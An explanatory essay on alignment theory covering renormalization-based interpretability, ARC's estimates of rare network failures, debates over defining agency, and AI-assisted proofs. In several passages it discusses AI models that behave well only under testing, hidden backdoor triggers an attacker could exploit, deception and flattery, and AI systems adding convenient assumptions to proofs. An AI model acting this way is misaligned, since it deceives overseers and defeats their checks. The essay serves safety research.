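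A class can also be too broad for any useful theorem. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that someone with realistic computing power could learn nothing more from its code than from running it. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that this applies to neural networks too. If the cryptographers are right, no practical method can find hidden behaviour in every possible network by inspecting the finished weights. A useful guarantee would have to cover a narrower class, such as networks monitored throughout training, and developers would have to show that their network belonged to it.

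### Coarse-graining 64 coin flips

One attempt to get guarantees from physics-style theory uses renormalization, a set of methods for working out which details of a system affect its large-scale behaviour. The basic step is coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description with a simpler one.

A row of 64 coin flips illustrates this. Heads count as +1 and tails as −1. Adding neighbouring numbers in pairs and dividing each sum by √2 leaves 32 numbers with the same variance as before. Six such steps in total reduce the row to one number.

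Each step multiplies any bias in the coin by √2. It also halves the fourth cumulant, one of a series of numbers that describe a distribution's shape. The first two cumulants are the mean and the variance, and the higher ones are all zero for a bell curve. For a fair coin, the fourth cumulant starts at −2 and reaches −0.03 after six steps. Physicists call quantities that grow under coarse-graining "relevant" and those that shrink "irrelevant". Since the higher cumulants all shrink, the result is close to a bell curve, and a physicist can describe it without knowing that it came from coins.

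| Result of 64 fair flips | True probability | Bell-curve estimate |
|---|---|---|
| At least 40 heads | 3.00% | 3.04% |
| At least 56 heads | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 64 heads | 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The bell curve approximates ordinary results very well, but it overestimates the probability of 64 heads in 64 fair coin tosses by a factor of about 31,000. Coarse-graining removes details that hardly affect typical results but matter a great deal for rare ones.

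### Scale-aware interpretability

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), including Dmitry Vaintrob, propose using renormalization to interpret neural networks. They argue that networks already organize information by scale. A language model, for example, tracks the topic and the speaker over long stretches of text, and grammar over short ones. Their clearest example is the diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and gradually removes it, so the overall composition appears before the textures.

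Some interpretability tools also have a kind of resolution. When researchers give a sparse autoencoder more latents, a single "scientist" latent may split into separate ones for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues want tools with a principled way to choose the resolution and a limit on how much the omitted detail can matter.

They call the property they need "separation of scales". If a coarse description of the network leaves out some details, changing only those details must not alter a chosen measurement, such as a test for deception, by more than a known amount ε. This limit would apply to rare and hostile changes as well as typical ones, so dangerous behaviour could not go unnoticed in the omitted details.

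So far this is a plan. Physicists can prove separation of scales for some systems and confirm it by experiment in others, but Greenspan and colleagues do not prove it for any trained network. They expect rigorous versions to hold at first only in toy models and under restricted conditions. Despite the paper's title, the guarantee they consider reasonably achievable is probabilistic, and a strict limit on every discarded component remains an ideal. They also leave their two main products to future work: a toy model that would do for renormalization what the toy model of superposition did for features, and a general tool to replace sparse autoencoders.

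Some basic choices are still open, including what "scale" means in a network. Physicists usually know what it means in their systems, because they can measure distance or energy. A network has several candidates, such as the length of a passage and the amount of variation along a direction of internal activity, but nobody knows which of them, or which combination, the network uses.

Greenspan and colleagues suggest testing a scheme by disturbing the supposedly irrelevant directions and checking that the measurement barely moves. But random disturbances could easily miss a problem. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a random disturbance typically has only 1/64 of its length along any particular direction. If one direction were dangerous, an attacker who pushed along it would have about 64 times the effect of a typical random disturbance of the same size, so a convincing test would have to search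 for the worst disturbance. The proposal does list a related danger from physics, the "dangerously irrelevant" quantity, which shrinks under coarse-graining but still has a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour.

### Assuming independence until shown otherwise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases its "heuristic arguments" on the way mathematicians guess at answers they can't prove. These arguments treat quantities as independent until someone finds a reason they are not.

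Pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, show how an estimate that assumes independence can be corrected when there is a specific reason for dependence. A number near n is prime with probability of about 1/ln n. If n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability of about 1/(ln n)², which predicts about 6,250 such pairs below a million. There are actually 8,169. The estimate ignores, among other things, that n + 2 is odd whenever n is odd. Allowing for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and every other prime raises the prediction to about 8,250, which is within 1% of the actual count, though neither estimate is a proof.

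Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* applies this to rare failures. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the catastrophe's probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing it by trial would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but measuring each condition separately would take only about three million in all. This shortcut works only if the conditions are independent. If a single hidden cause produced all three, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

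ARC therefore rules out estimators that extrapolate from tested to untested behaviour. Suppose someone checks 100 of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ and finds that 60 have an even number of prime factors. A pollster would estimate that 60% of all the numbers do. ARC's kind of estimator treats odd and even counts as equally likely and independent from one number to the next, so it estimates 50.0000009%. ARC notes that the independence assumption would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Under the same rule, a million harmless answers from a chatbot are not evidence about how it will respond to the next prompt. Confidence about that response has to come from analysing the weights, because a model that behaves well only during tests would also give a million harmless answers.

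The analysis doesn't have to make sense to people. ARC expects that an adequate explanation of a network may be as large and as hard to read as the network itself, and wants an algorithm to turn that explanation into an estimate.

### Rare outputs in small transformers

In 2024 Wu and Hilton tested some of these ideas on transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random strings of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters or English words, and tried to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. They selected tokens for which this probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, as measured over about 4.3 billion runs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so even the most common of these tokens would probably never be the top choice in a plain random sample of that size.

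Two of the methods used importance sampling, which searches for strings that produce the token and then corrects for the search. If the search makes a string a thousand times more common than normal, each appearance counts as a thousandth of one. Another method recorded the model's final internal state for many random strings and split each state into two uncorrelated parts. Treating the parts as independent, it then combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate was the share of these that produced the token.

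The search methods were the most accurate, and the independence method also beat plain sampling. But a search has to find at least one input that produces the rare output. Wu and Hilton's counterexample is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen code, but treating the codes as random gives an estimated probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶ for that code.

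Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and found that the independence method overestimates probabilities, especially the smallest ones. As with the radio leak, two uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. The models' internal activity also contains outliers that would be very unlikely under a bell curve.

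Parulekar and Liu's method approaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. For example, nine steps that each succeed one time in ten give a probability of one in a billion. The method was less biased than the older one but more erratic, and it badly underestimated some probabilities for hexadecimal strings because it assumed the wrong tails for the distribution of the model's internal activity. When they penalised underestimates heavily, as a safety engineer might, the older method scored better because it tended to overestimate. They also point out that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know for a real failure.

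All these experiments concern a single token after a string of independently chosen ones. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviour people worry about probably involves long texts or a series of actions. They suggest that a second model could judge whether a whole output was harmful, which would give even a vaguely defined failure a definite probability.

### Estimates without running the network

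ARC's newest results are in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP is a plain network of layers, and here all its weights are random. The inputs follow a bell curve, and the method calculates how each layer changes the mean, variance and higher cumulants of the network's activity, up to some order K. It estimates the network's average output without running any inputs through it.

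For the same amount of computation, on networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error with two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth with four. They did even better on rare events. In one test, Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output neuron would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. When the probability was about two in a million, that many samples would almost always give an estimate of zero, but their method had a typical error below 30%.

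Wu and colleagues also prove that for any fixed depth, their method beats sampling once the network is wide enough. The proof covers networks with polynomial activations, whereas the main experiments used ReLUs. More importantly, the result describes an average over random weights, and weights are no longer random after training. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the present method would discard them. ARC hopes to monitor training, record new structure as it forms, and give that record to the estimator. But its researchers don't yet have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

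The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has opened a public contest to improve its methods for random networks. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC concedes that these methods "break down as the depth grows". AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, says trained networks are the ultimate goal and calls them "remarkably hard".

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, he says it is very likely that all computational behaviour has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. He adds that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

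### When a correction term gives warning

Bernoulli's formula for the pendulum comes with a warning, because the next term in the series becomes large where the formula starts to fail. Something similar works for random networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their squared error is at most a constant times

(depth/width)^K,

where the constant depends on K. This is the same ratio that controls the finite-width corrections of Roberts, Yaida and Hanin. With 4 hidden layers of 256 neurons, the ratio is 0.016, so each extra order of cumulants should help a great deal. With 12 layers of 16 neurons it is 0.75, and an extra order may do more harm than good if the constant grows. In the experiments, extra orders did sometimes make the estimates worse in deep, narrow networks. Anyone can calculate the ratio before using the method, so it does give advance warning, but only for untrained networks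 and only on average.

For trained networks, the closest thing to such a warning is probably the sharpness threshold, 2/η. When the measured sharpness approaches it, researchers know that a description of training as smooth descent is about to fail. But the threshold concerns the course of training, and a network can cross it without any change in how often it gives a dangerous answer.

Researchers can also check estimates against samples. If an analysis of the weights predicts that a yes-or-no output will be "yes" 50% of the time, but it is "yes" in 49% of 10,000 runs, the analysis has probably missed something. Researchers can't make this comparison for a failure that never appears in the samples.

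The chatbot with a 20-feature trigger shows why a small correction term can be falsely reassuring. Let each feature xᵢ be +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent. The trigger is then

(1 + x₁)/2 × (1 + x₂)/2 × … × (1 + x₂₀)/2,

which equals 1 when all the features are present and 0 otherwise. Multiplying this out gives 1,048,576 terms, one for each possible combination of features, and every term has the same size, about one millionth. Suppose a theorist keeps only the terms that involve up to three features. That leaves 1,351 terms, which give exactly the right average. But when all 20 features are present they add up to 0.0013 instead of 1. No omitted term is larger than the ones the theorist kept, so the size of the next term gives no warning. The omitted terms mostly cancel on ordinary prompts, and all point the same way on the one prompt an attacker would choose.

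To rule out such a trigger, a theorist would need either a limit on the sum of all the omitted terms, which separation of scales would provide, or a method for recognizing the 20-feature test in the weights, which ARC wants its explanations to provide. Nobody appears to have demonstrated either for a trained language model. Even a successful analysis would apply only to the network analysed, so developers would have to repeat it for each more capable successor. A theorem about a whole class of systems could cover a successor before anyone built it, but only if developers could show that the successor met the theorem's assumptions.

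## Whether agency has an exact definition, and how one would know

Theorists need an exact definition of an agent to prove a theorem about all agents. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether they can find one, asking if intelligence is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness.

### Momentum and fitness

Momentum is mass times velocity, and its total stays the same when objects collide. If a 2-kilogram cart moving at 3 metres per second hits a 1-kilogram cart at rest and sticks to it, the pair moves off at 2 metres per second, whether the carts are steel or wood. Fitness, roughly an organism's success at leaving descendants, is as central to biology as momentum is to physics, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. The effect of a trait depends on the environment, so thick fur raises fitness in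 the Arctic but lowers it in a desert. Ngo argued that a full formula would have to describe practically the whole organism and its environment.

In Ngo's view, people who work on agent foundations tend to treat intelligence like momentum, as something that a simple, powerful theory can describe. They also expect there to be an ideal way of making decisions, and they regard contradictory preferences as a serious fault. Ngo called this outlook "rationality realism" and doubted it because intelligence in humans, animals and neural networks looks messy.

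Abram Demski replied that rationality is probably closer to fitness than to momentum, and that the difference hardly affects whether people should study it. Biologists needed the theory of evolution even though fitness has no simple formula.

Population genetics illustrates what such a theory can do. Suppose 1% of a population carries a gene that gives its carriers 1% more offspring. Each generation multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1.01, so the gene reaches half the population after about 460 generations. The calculation takes the 1% advantage as a measured number and doesn't explain how the gene produces it. It also assumes that generations don't overlap and that the advantage never changes, which is only roughly true of real populations. A theory of agency at this level would contain exact mathematics but look a lot like physics-style modelling.

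Agency might also be harder to formalize than fitness. One participant in the discussion thought the real contrast was between momentum and the bystander effect, people's tendency to help less when others are present. Psychologists can describe this effect but have no general equation for it. Another participant imagined a world in which theories of rationality could only be about as precise as theories of why England industrialized first. Both agreed that exact models such as AIXI would be much less interesting in that world.

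Ngo later restated the disagreement as a question of how much the limit of unbounded intelligence reveals about the AI systems people are worried about. Einstein learned a great deal from imagining extreme speeds. But "perfect fitness" makes little sense, and a biologist would probably learn little from imagining an organism with infinitely many children. Ngo suspected that "perfect rationality" was like "perfect fitness", and that AIXI and logical induction were both studies of perfect rationality.

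Demski shared some of this doubt about the limit but objected to the second example, because logical induction is about reasoners with limited computing power. He described the research as starting with idealized rationality and trying to drag it down to earth. Ngo answered that this won't get far if the starting point is incoherent. Logical induction partly supports both positions, since its computing power is limited but its guarantees hold only eventually.

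In a comment on *Agent foundations*, Ngo has since reported a dramatic reversal of position and now accepts something very close to rationality realism. Ngo added that researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

### Whether a subject is messy or only looks it

John Wentworth argues that a subject's apparent messiness is only weak evidence that it lacks exact concepts, because every subject looks messy until somebody finds the right ones. As an undergraduate, Wentworth believed that biology was inherently messy and argued with an adviser that some of their research goals were unrealistic for that reason. Wentworth now thinks this was completely wrong.

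One reader asked how anyone could tell a messy subject from a bad description of a tidy one. Without a way to tell, people could always blame the mess on the wrong concepts, and nothing would count against Wentworth's view. Wentworth had suggested that it would count against the view if many clever people failed to find a clean concept despite strong incentives. A series of apparently hopeless subjects that turned out to be tidy would support it. Wentworth had seen this happen in biology, but one person's experience of one science is a small sample.

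Wentworth also offered a more speculative argument that no subject can be messy in the important sense, because anything without simple structure behaves like random noise, and noise is easy to describe. If any one of billions of butterflies could redirect a hurricane, measuring the wings of a million would reveal almost nothing about the hurricane's path, so a forecaster may as well treat the path as random. Another participant replied that a messy room isn't random, because it has plenty of structure, though not in a form people can easily use. A trained network may likewise have structure that is hard to use.

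Even an exact theory of agents might leave human values without an exact definition. One participant imagined a complete account of how a person's preferences arise and change, and asked what an AI system should then do. It can't satisfy all the person's present preferences, because they contradict each other. If it aims to leave the person pleased in hindsight, it could succeed by brainwashing them. Choosing the system's aim is partly a moral question, and people's opinions about it are as messy as their other preferences.

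### Altair's comparison with computability

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair defends looking for a definition of agency by thought alone. Altair argues that agency, like computation, doesn't depend on what a system is made of. Once people had a good definition of computation, they could answer important questions about it without checking the physical world. Archimedes probably couldn't have worked out the theory of computation, because nothing in his life would have suggested the idea of a computing machine. But Altair thinks that people in Charles Babbage's time, a century before Turing, could have done so without knowing anything about transistors.

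Altair believes that researchers have already seen enough agents, including themselves, but do not understand the information they have. To Altair, being asked which experiments are planned feels like being asked "why I haven't soldered up a prototype."

Without experiments, theorists need another way to recognise the right definition. Altair discusses this in a dialogue about chaos theory published by Alex and Elizabeth. Anyone can check a claim about how fast an apple falls by dropping one, but there is no such test for a definition of "effective method". According to Altair, Turing's definition succeeded because mathematicians read it and found that it cleared up their confusion, and Claude Shannon's definition of information succeeded the same way. Altair expects a theory of agency to win acceptance like this too, when somebody publishes a framework and readers agree that it is right.

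Altair concedes that people can feel their confusion has gone even when their beliefs make no sense. Turing's definition of computability had better evidence than that feeling, since very different definitions turned out to pick out the same functions. Nothing similar has happened for agency. For example, infra-Bayesian and Bayesian agents bet differently on Ellsberg's urn, so those two definitions are not equivalent.

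### Selection effects and missing feedback

In the longest reply to the essay, an anonymous critic argued that stories about Turing and Einstein suffer from a selection effect. People remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that never did. Computation may also have been unusually easy to formalize. Many other ideas that seem to make intuitive sense have never had a good formal definition, and Altair's comparison assumes agency isn't one of them.

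The critic's other complaint was about feedback. For every mathematical model that captures something important about the world, there are many similar-looking ones that don't, and scientists tell them apart by checking predictions. A theorist who can't think of a relevant experiment can keep proving correct theorems about the wrong thing indefinitely. The critic also asked whether Altair's theory would apply to humans or to existing AI models. If these are too muddled to count as agents, the first really powerful AI systems may be too, and the theory would then fail when people needed it.

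A commenter called aysja answered by listing concepts that people found mainly by thinking. The list includes Galileo's idea of velocity at an instant, Einstein's analysis of simultaneity, Rolf Landauer's lower limit on the energy needed for computing, Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal", and Turing's machines. aysja added that most experiments also fail to produce anything useful, and that a low success rate is acceptable if the successes are valuable enough.

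The critic replied that a failed experiment at least gets rid of a bad theory, and that the theories on the list are there because scientists went on to test them. This fits most of the examples. Schrödinger's prediction is famous because biologists later found that DNA matched it. Turing's machines fit less well, because mathematicians accepted them without any experiment. The list is good evidence that thought can produce the right concept, but in most of these cases people needed tests to find out that it was right.

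Altair thought the critic had read the essay too literally. "Experiments" meant things like training a neural network, not every kind of contact with reality, and Altair constantly worries about whether assumptions match the real world. After more than three years of work, Altair didn't yet have a theory that made strong claims, so there was nothing to test, and there might not be for a few more years. This is a reasonable answer for an individual researcher, but it means the method hasn't yet produced any results that support the confidence expressed in the essay.

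Mateusz Bagiński suggested that agency might be more like the subjects of complex systems research than like computation. In that field, theorists can prove some neat results but have to learn the rest by observation and simulation. One example is Kleiber's law, which relates an animal's energy use to its mass. An animal 10,000 times heavier than another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Biologists discovered the pattern by measurement, and Geoffrey West and colleagues later explained it through the networks that carry supplies around the body. Bagiński considers it an open question which kind of theory agency will need.

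### The agents of late 2026

In the essay, Altair also gives a more practical reason for avoiding experiments: powerful agents don't exist and would be too dangerous to build just for an experiment. Altair adds that existing models don't display the phenomenon the essay seeks to understand. Both claims were easier to defend in August 2025 than they are now.

A year later, Anthropic reported on AI agents that do alignment research by themselves. The agents look for training methods that reduce common faults in a model, such as deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to trick it. They propose a method, test it, study the result and repeat the process for hours. The right definition of agency should cover a system like this, or theorists need to explain what the system lacks.

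Part of Altair's argument still holds. Nobody can safely observe what an AI system does when it is able to defeat every attempt to correct it, and its behaviour might change at that point. Experiments on weaker agents can't settle whether it would, just as watching small swings doesn't show what a pendulum does near the top. But they can show whether a definition works at all, and there would be little reason to apply a definition to more capable systems if it failed on the weaker ones.

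The critic had asked specifically for a measure of how far a given system behaves like an agent. Researchers could start by asking an AI system to choose between every pair of options from a list of 20. Choices are inconsistent when they form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Of the 1,140 possible sets of three options, about 285 would form cycles if the system chose at random. A system that maximized a fixed utility function would produce no cycles, except among options it valued equally. The count would measure how well the standard model of an agent fits the system, but it wouldn't settle what an agent is, because a program that always picks the first option in alphabetical order would also score zero.

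Cole Wyeth predicted that ordinary language models, without special training, would be reasonably good at continuing sequences drawn from the "universal distribution" that AIXI uses to make predictions. This distribution gives any sequence a probability that depends on which computer programs could generate it. Experiments apparently found that the models were reasonably good at this, though Wyeth calls the evidence very loose, and it concerns prediction more than choice. Still, an idea from agent foundations led to a falsifiable forecast about existing models. The exact definition of a belief state did too, by specifying a fractal before anyone looked for it in a transformer.

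In a reply to another reader, Altair also wrote of wanting a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. *The Plan*, an update on Wentworth's work for 2025, adds that if abstraction is a natural phenomenon, theorists can also get feedback by checking their mathematics against many ordinary physical systems, which need not be AIs. So defenders of exact definitions allow more testing in practice than the essay's most quoted lines suggest.

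### What a proof checker confirms

Until recently, proving theorems about a new definition took experts months or years. In 2022 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow still thought an AI system that could fill in the details of an informal proof was a distant dream. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch, Fortnow admits that he failed to imagine that AI models would soon find the proofs themselves. *Open No More* (2026), on the same blog, describes OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems. The AI had solved under 10% of the problems it received.

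Ordinary theoretical work has changed too. In *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, Kearns and Roth (2026) report that AI tools can turn a high-level sketch into a rigorous proof, and compare the effect on machine learning theory to AI's effect on programming.

Alignment theorists have begun to use AI in this way. The clearest case is the repaired theorem about natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell had spent most of four months on the flawed proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Lorell then needed about a month with language models to produce the proof that Lean accepted. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a project that Ngo mentored, also used substantial AI assistance for its mathematics. It studies how a person's present and future selves can work against each other, even when the person discounts the future consistently.

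A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions as written, but not that they express what the author meant. One contributor extended Lorell's theorem to any number of observables, with a proof that Lean accepted, and later noticed that it covered the wrong kind of latent. The contributor had wanted latents that can be recovered from each observable alone, but the proof dealt with latents that can be recovered when any one observable is missing, which is a weaker condition. A secret split among three people so that any two can reconstruct it meets only the weaker condition. The contributor soon proved the intended version as well. Another participant warned that AI systems sometimes add assumptions to make a proof easier.

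These slips are fairly easy to fix, because a careful reader can compare the formal statement with the intended one. It is much harder to tell whether the intended statement was worth proving. Lean can check the proof of a theorem about natural latents, but it can't check whether human concepts are natural latents.

Proofs that are easy to produce can still help indirectly, since a definition with absurd consequences is probably wrong and theorists can now find those consequences much sooner. Lorell's theorem limited the sum of a latent's two errors. In the discussion of it, one participant hoped for a tidier version, in which the deterministic latent would do at least as well as the stochastic one on mediation and have a redundancy error at most a constant multiple of the stochastic latent's. Another participant's AI model quickly produced a counterexample. Let X be a fair coin and let Y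 usually match it. A stochastic latent that reveals X one time in a hundred, and is otherwise blank, does slightly better on mediation than no latent at all and has a tiny redundancy error. A deterministic latent can't be blank at random, so to do as well on mediation it must have about the full redundancy error of revealing X, which is a hundred times larger. This ratio grows without limit as the stochastic latent reveals X more rarely, so no constant multiple is large enough.

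This helps with finding definitions, but people can also end up with many proofs in areas where proofs are easy to get. The participant who had hoped for the tidier version admitted spending many tokens on the problem even though they didn't think it especially important to the wider research. Lorell didn't write out the first machine-found proof in prose because it was too ugly to read, and hoped that a simpler one would bring some insight.

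### When an assumption turns out to be false

The best recent lesson in how exact theories fail comes from computer science. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time is roughly

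2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The factor that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c is small enough. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, theorists had cared about the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) because so many other results followed from it. For example, finding k people who all know each other in a network of n takes about n^k steps if one tries every group. Theorists had proved that if ETH is true, no method can do much better. That proof is still valid, but it no longer gives any reason to think the problem is hard, because ETH is false.

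A proof that an AI system is safe could lose its support in the same way, without containing any mistake. Kosoy partly anticipates this in defending proofs, because a proof lists its assumptions. When ETH fell, theorists could tell exactly which results depended on it, which nobody could do for a belief based on general experience. But listing an assumption doesn't make it reliable. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why theorists believed two similar conjectures. The main reasons were that many people had looked for a faster method and failed, and that the conjectures seemed true.

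Wentworth's test for a messy subject also relies on clever people having searched and found nothing. That evidence looks weaker after October 2026. If people could miss an algorithm for 27 years, they could miss a definition of agency too, so their failure to find one so far is little evidence either way. Specialists' expectations have also been unreliable in the other direction. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch recalls wondering whether a new method for multiplying matrices might be the best possible, but never considering that anyone would prove it, which OpenAI did within weeks.

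ETH also shows how much an exact definition can differ from the idea behind it. People informally took the hypothesis to mean that 3-SAT is hard, but its formal statement was about what happens as n grows without limit. Ignoring constants and using logarithms to base 2, the factor in the new algorithm's exponent is 0.75 when n is 2^64 and still 0.31 when n is 2^1024, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. With the constants included, Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. It will therefore never help solve a real problem. Szeider also read the formal statement that Lean had checked and confirmed that it expresses the intended result with a slightly weaker bound.

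One participant in the discussion of Ngo's question had hoped that a theory of intelligence would guide AI engineers as complexity theory guides people who design algorithms. The comparison still seems fair, but it is now less flattering. Complexity theory's proofs still hold, but the field's most trusted conjecture about 3-SAT turned out to be false, in a way that will make no noticeable difference to engineers. The anonymous critic had complained about this problem in a footnote a year earlier, saying that a theorem about running times is of little use unless one knows where it applies.

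### Automated experiments

AI has made experiments easier as well as proofs, so it doesn't clearly strengthen the case for starting with definitions. Anthropic's agents worked on ten kinds of alignment failure, and after six hours of trial and error they beat, on average, the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't help. The comparison with the researchers favours the agents somewhat, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop one idea and couldn't revise it after seeing the results. However, the agents' methods also worked on a benchmark they had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

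Anthropic chose these failures partly because proxies can measure success. Those proxies make the automation possible but also expose it to Goodhart's law. Getting an invalid proof past a proof checker is much harder. Physics-style modelling falls between the two. Modellers can have agents fit a formula to a hundred small networks and test it on a hundred new ones, and it is difficult to fake a formula that predicts results nobody has seen. The test still covers only the networks and quantities that somebody chose to measure.

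In early 2026, AI seems to have helped more with experiments than with theory, even for researchers looking for definitions. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a discussion that began in March, a collaborator of Lorell's reported that language models were mostly useful as a better search engine. On anything new they were "almost always useless", and wrote sentences that sounded relevant but meant nothing. They could, however, write code for a simple empirical test, and the code usually tested what the researchers had asked for. When somebody asked about newer models, the answer was that it was too early to tell. Lorell's machine-checked proof and the October results show that AI's help with theory has since caught up quickly, at least on problems that somebody has already stated exactly.

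Finding the right statement to prove is a different skill from proving it, and there is less sign that AI has made finding one easy. *The Plan* predicts that human understanding will remain the main bottleneck, because people have to tell real progress from plausible rubbish. Fortnow likewise expects that settling whether P equals NP will take new techniques that AI won't come up with alone, but gives up predicting what AI will prove next in the same post.

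For people seeking an exact definition of agency, easier experiments may matter more than easier proofs. A theorist can now have a computer check a hundred consequences of a definition and still not know whether it describes any agent. An AI agent that can write simple empirical tests could take a few days to look for natural latents inside a small trained network, or to count the cycles in another agent's choices. Experiments this quick are worth running, even though Altair wrote that they would only be "checking a box on a bureaucratic form".
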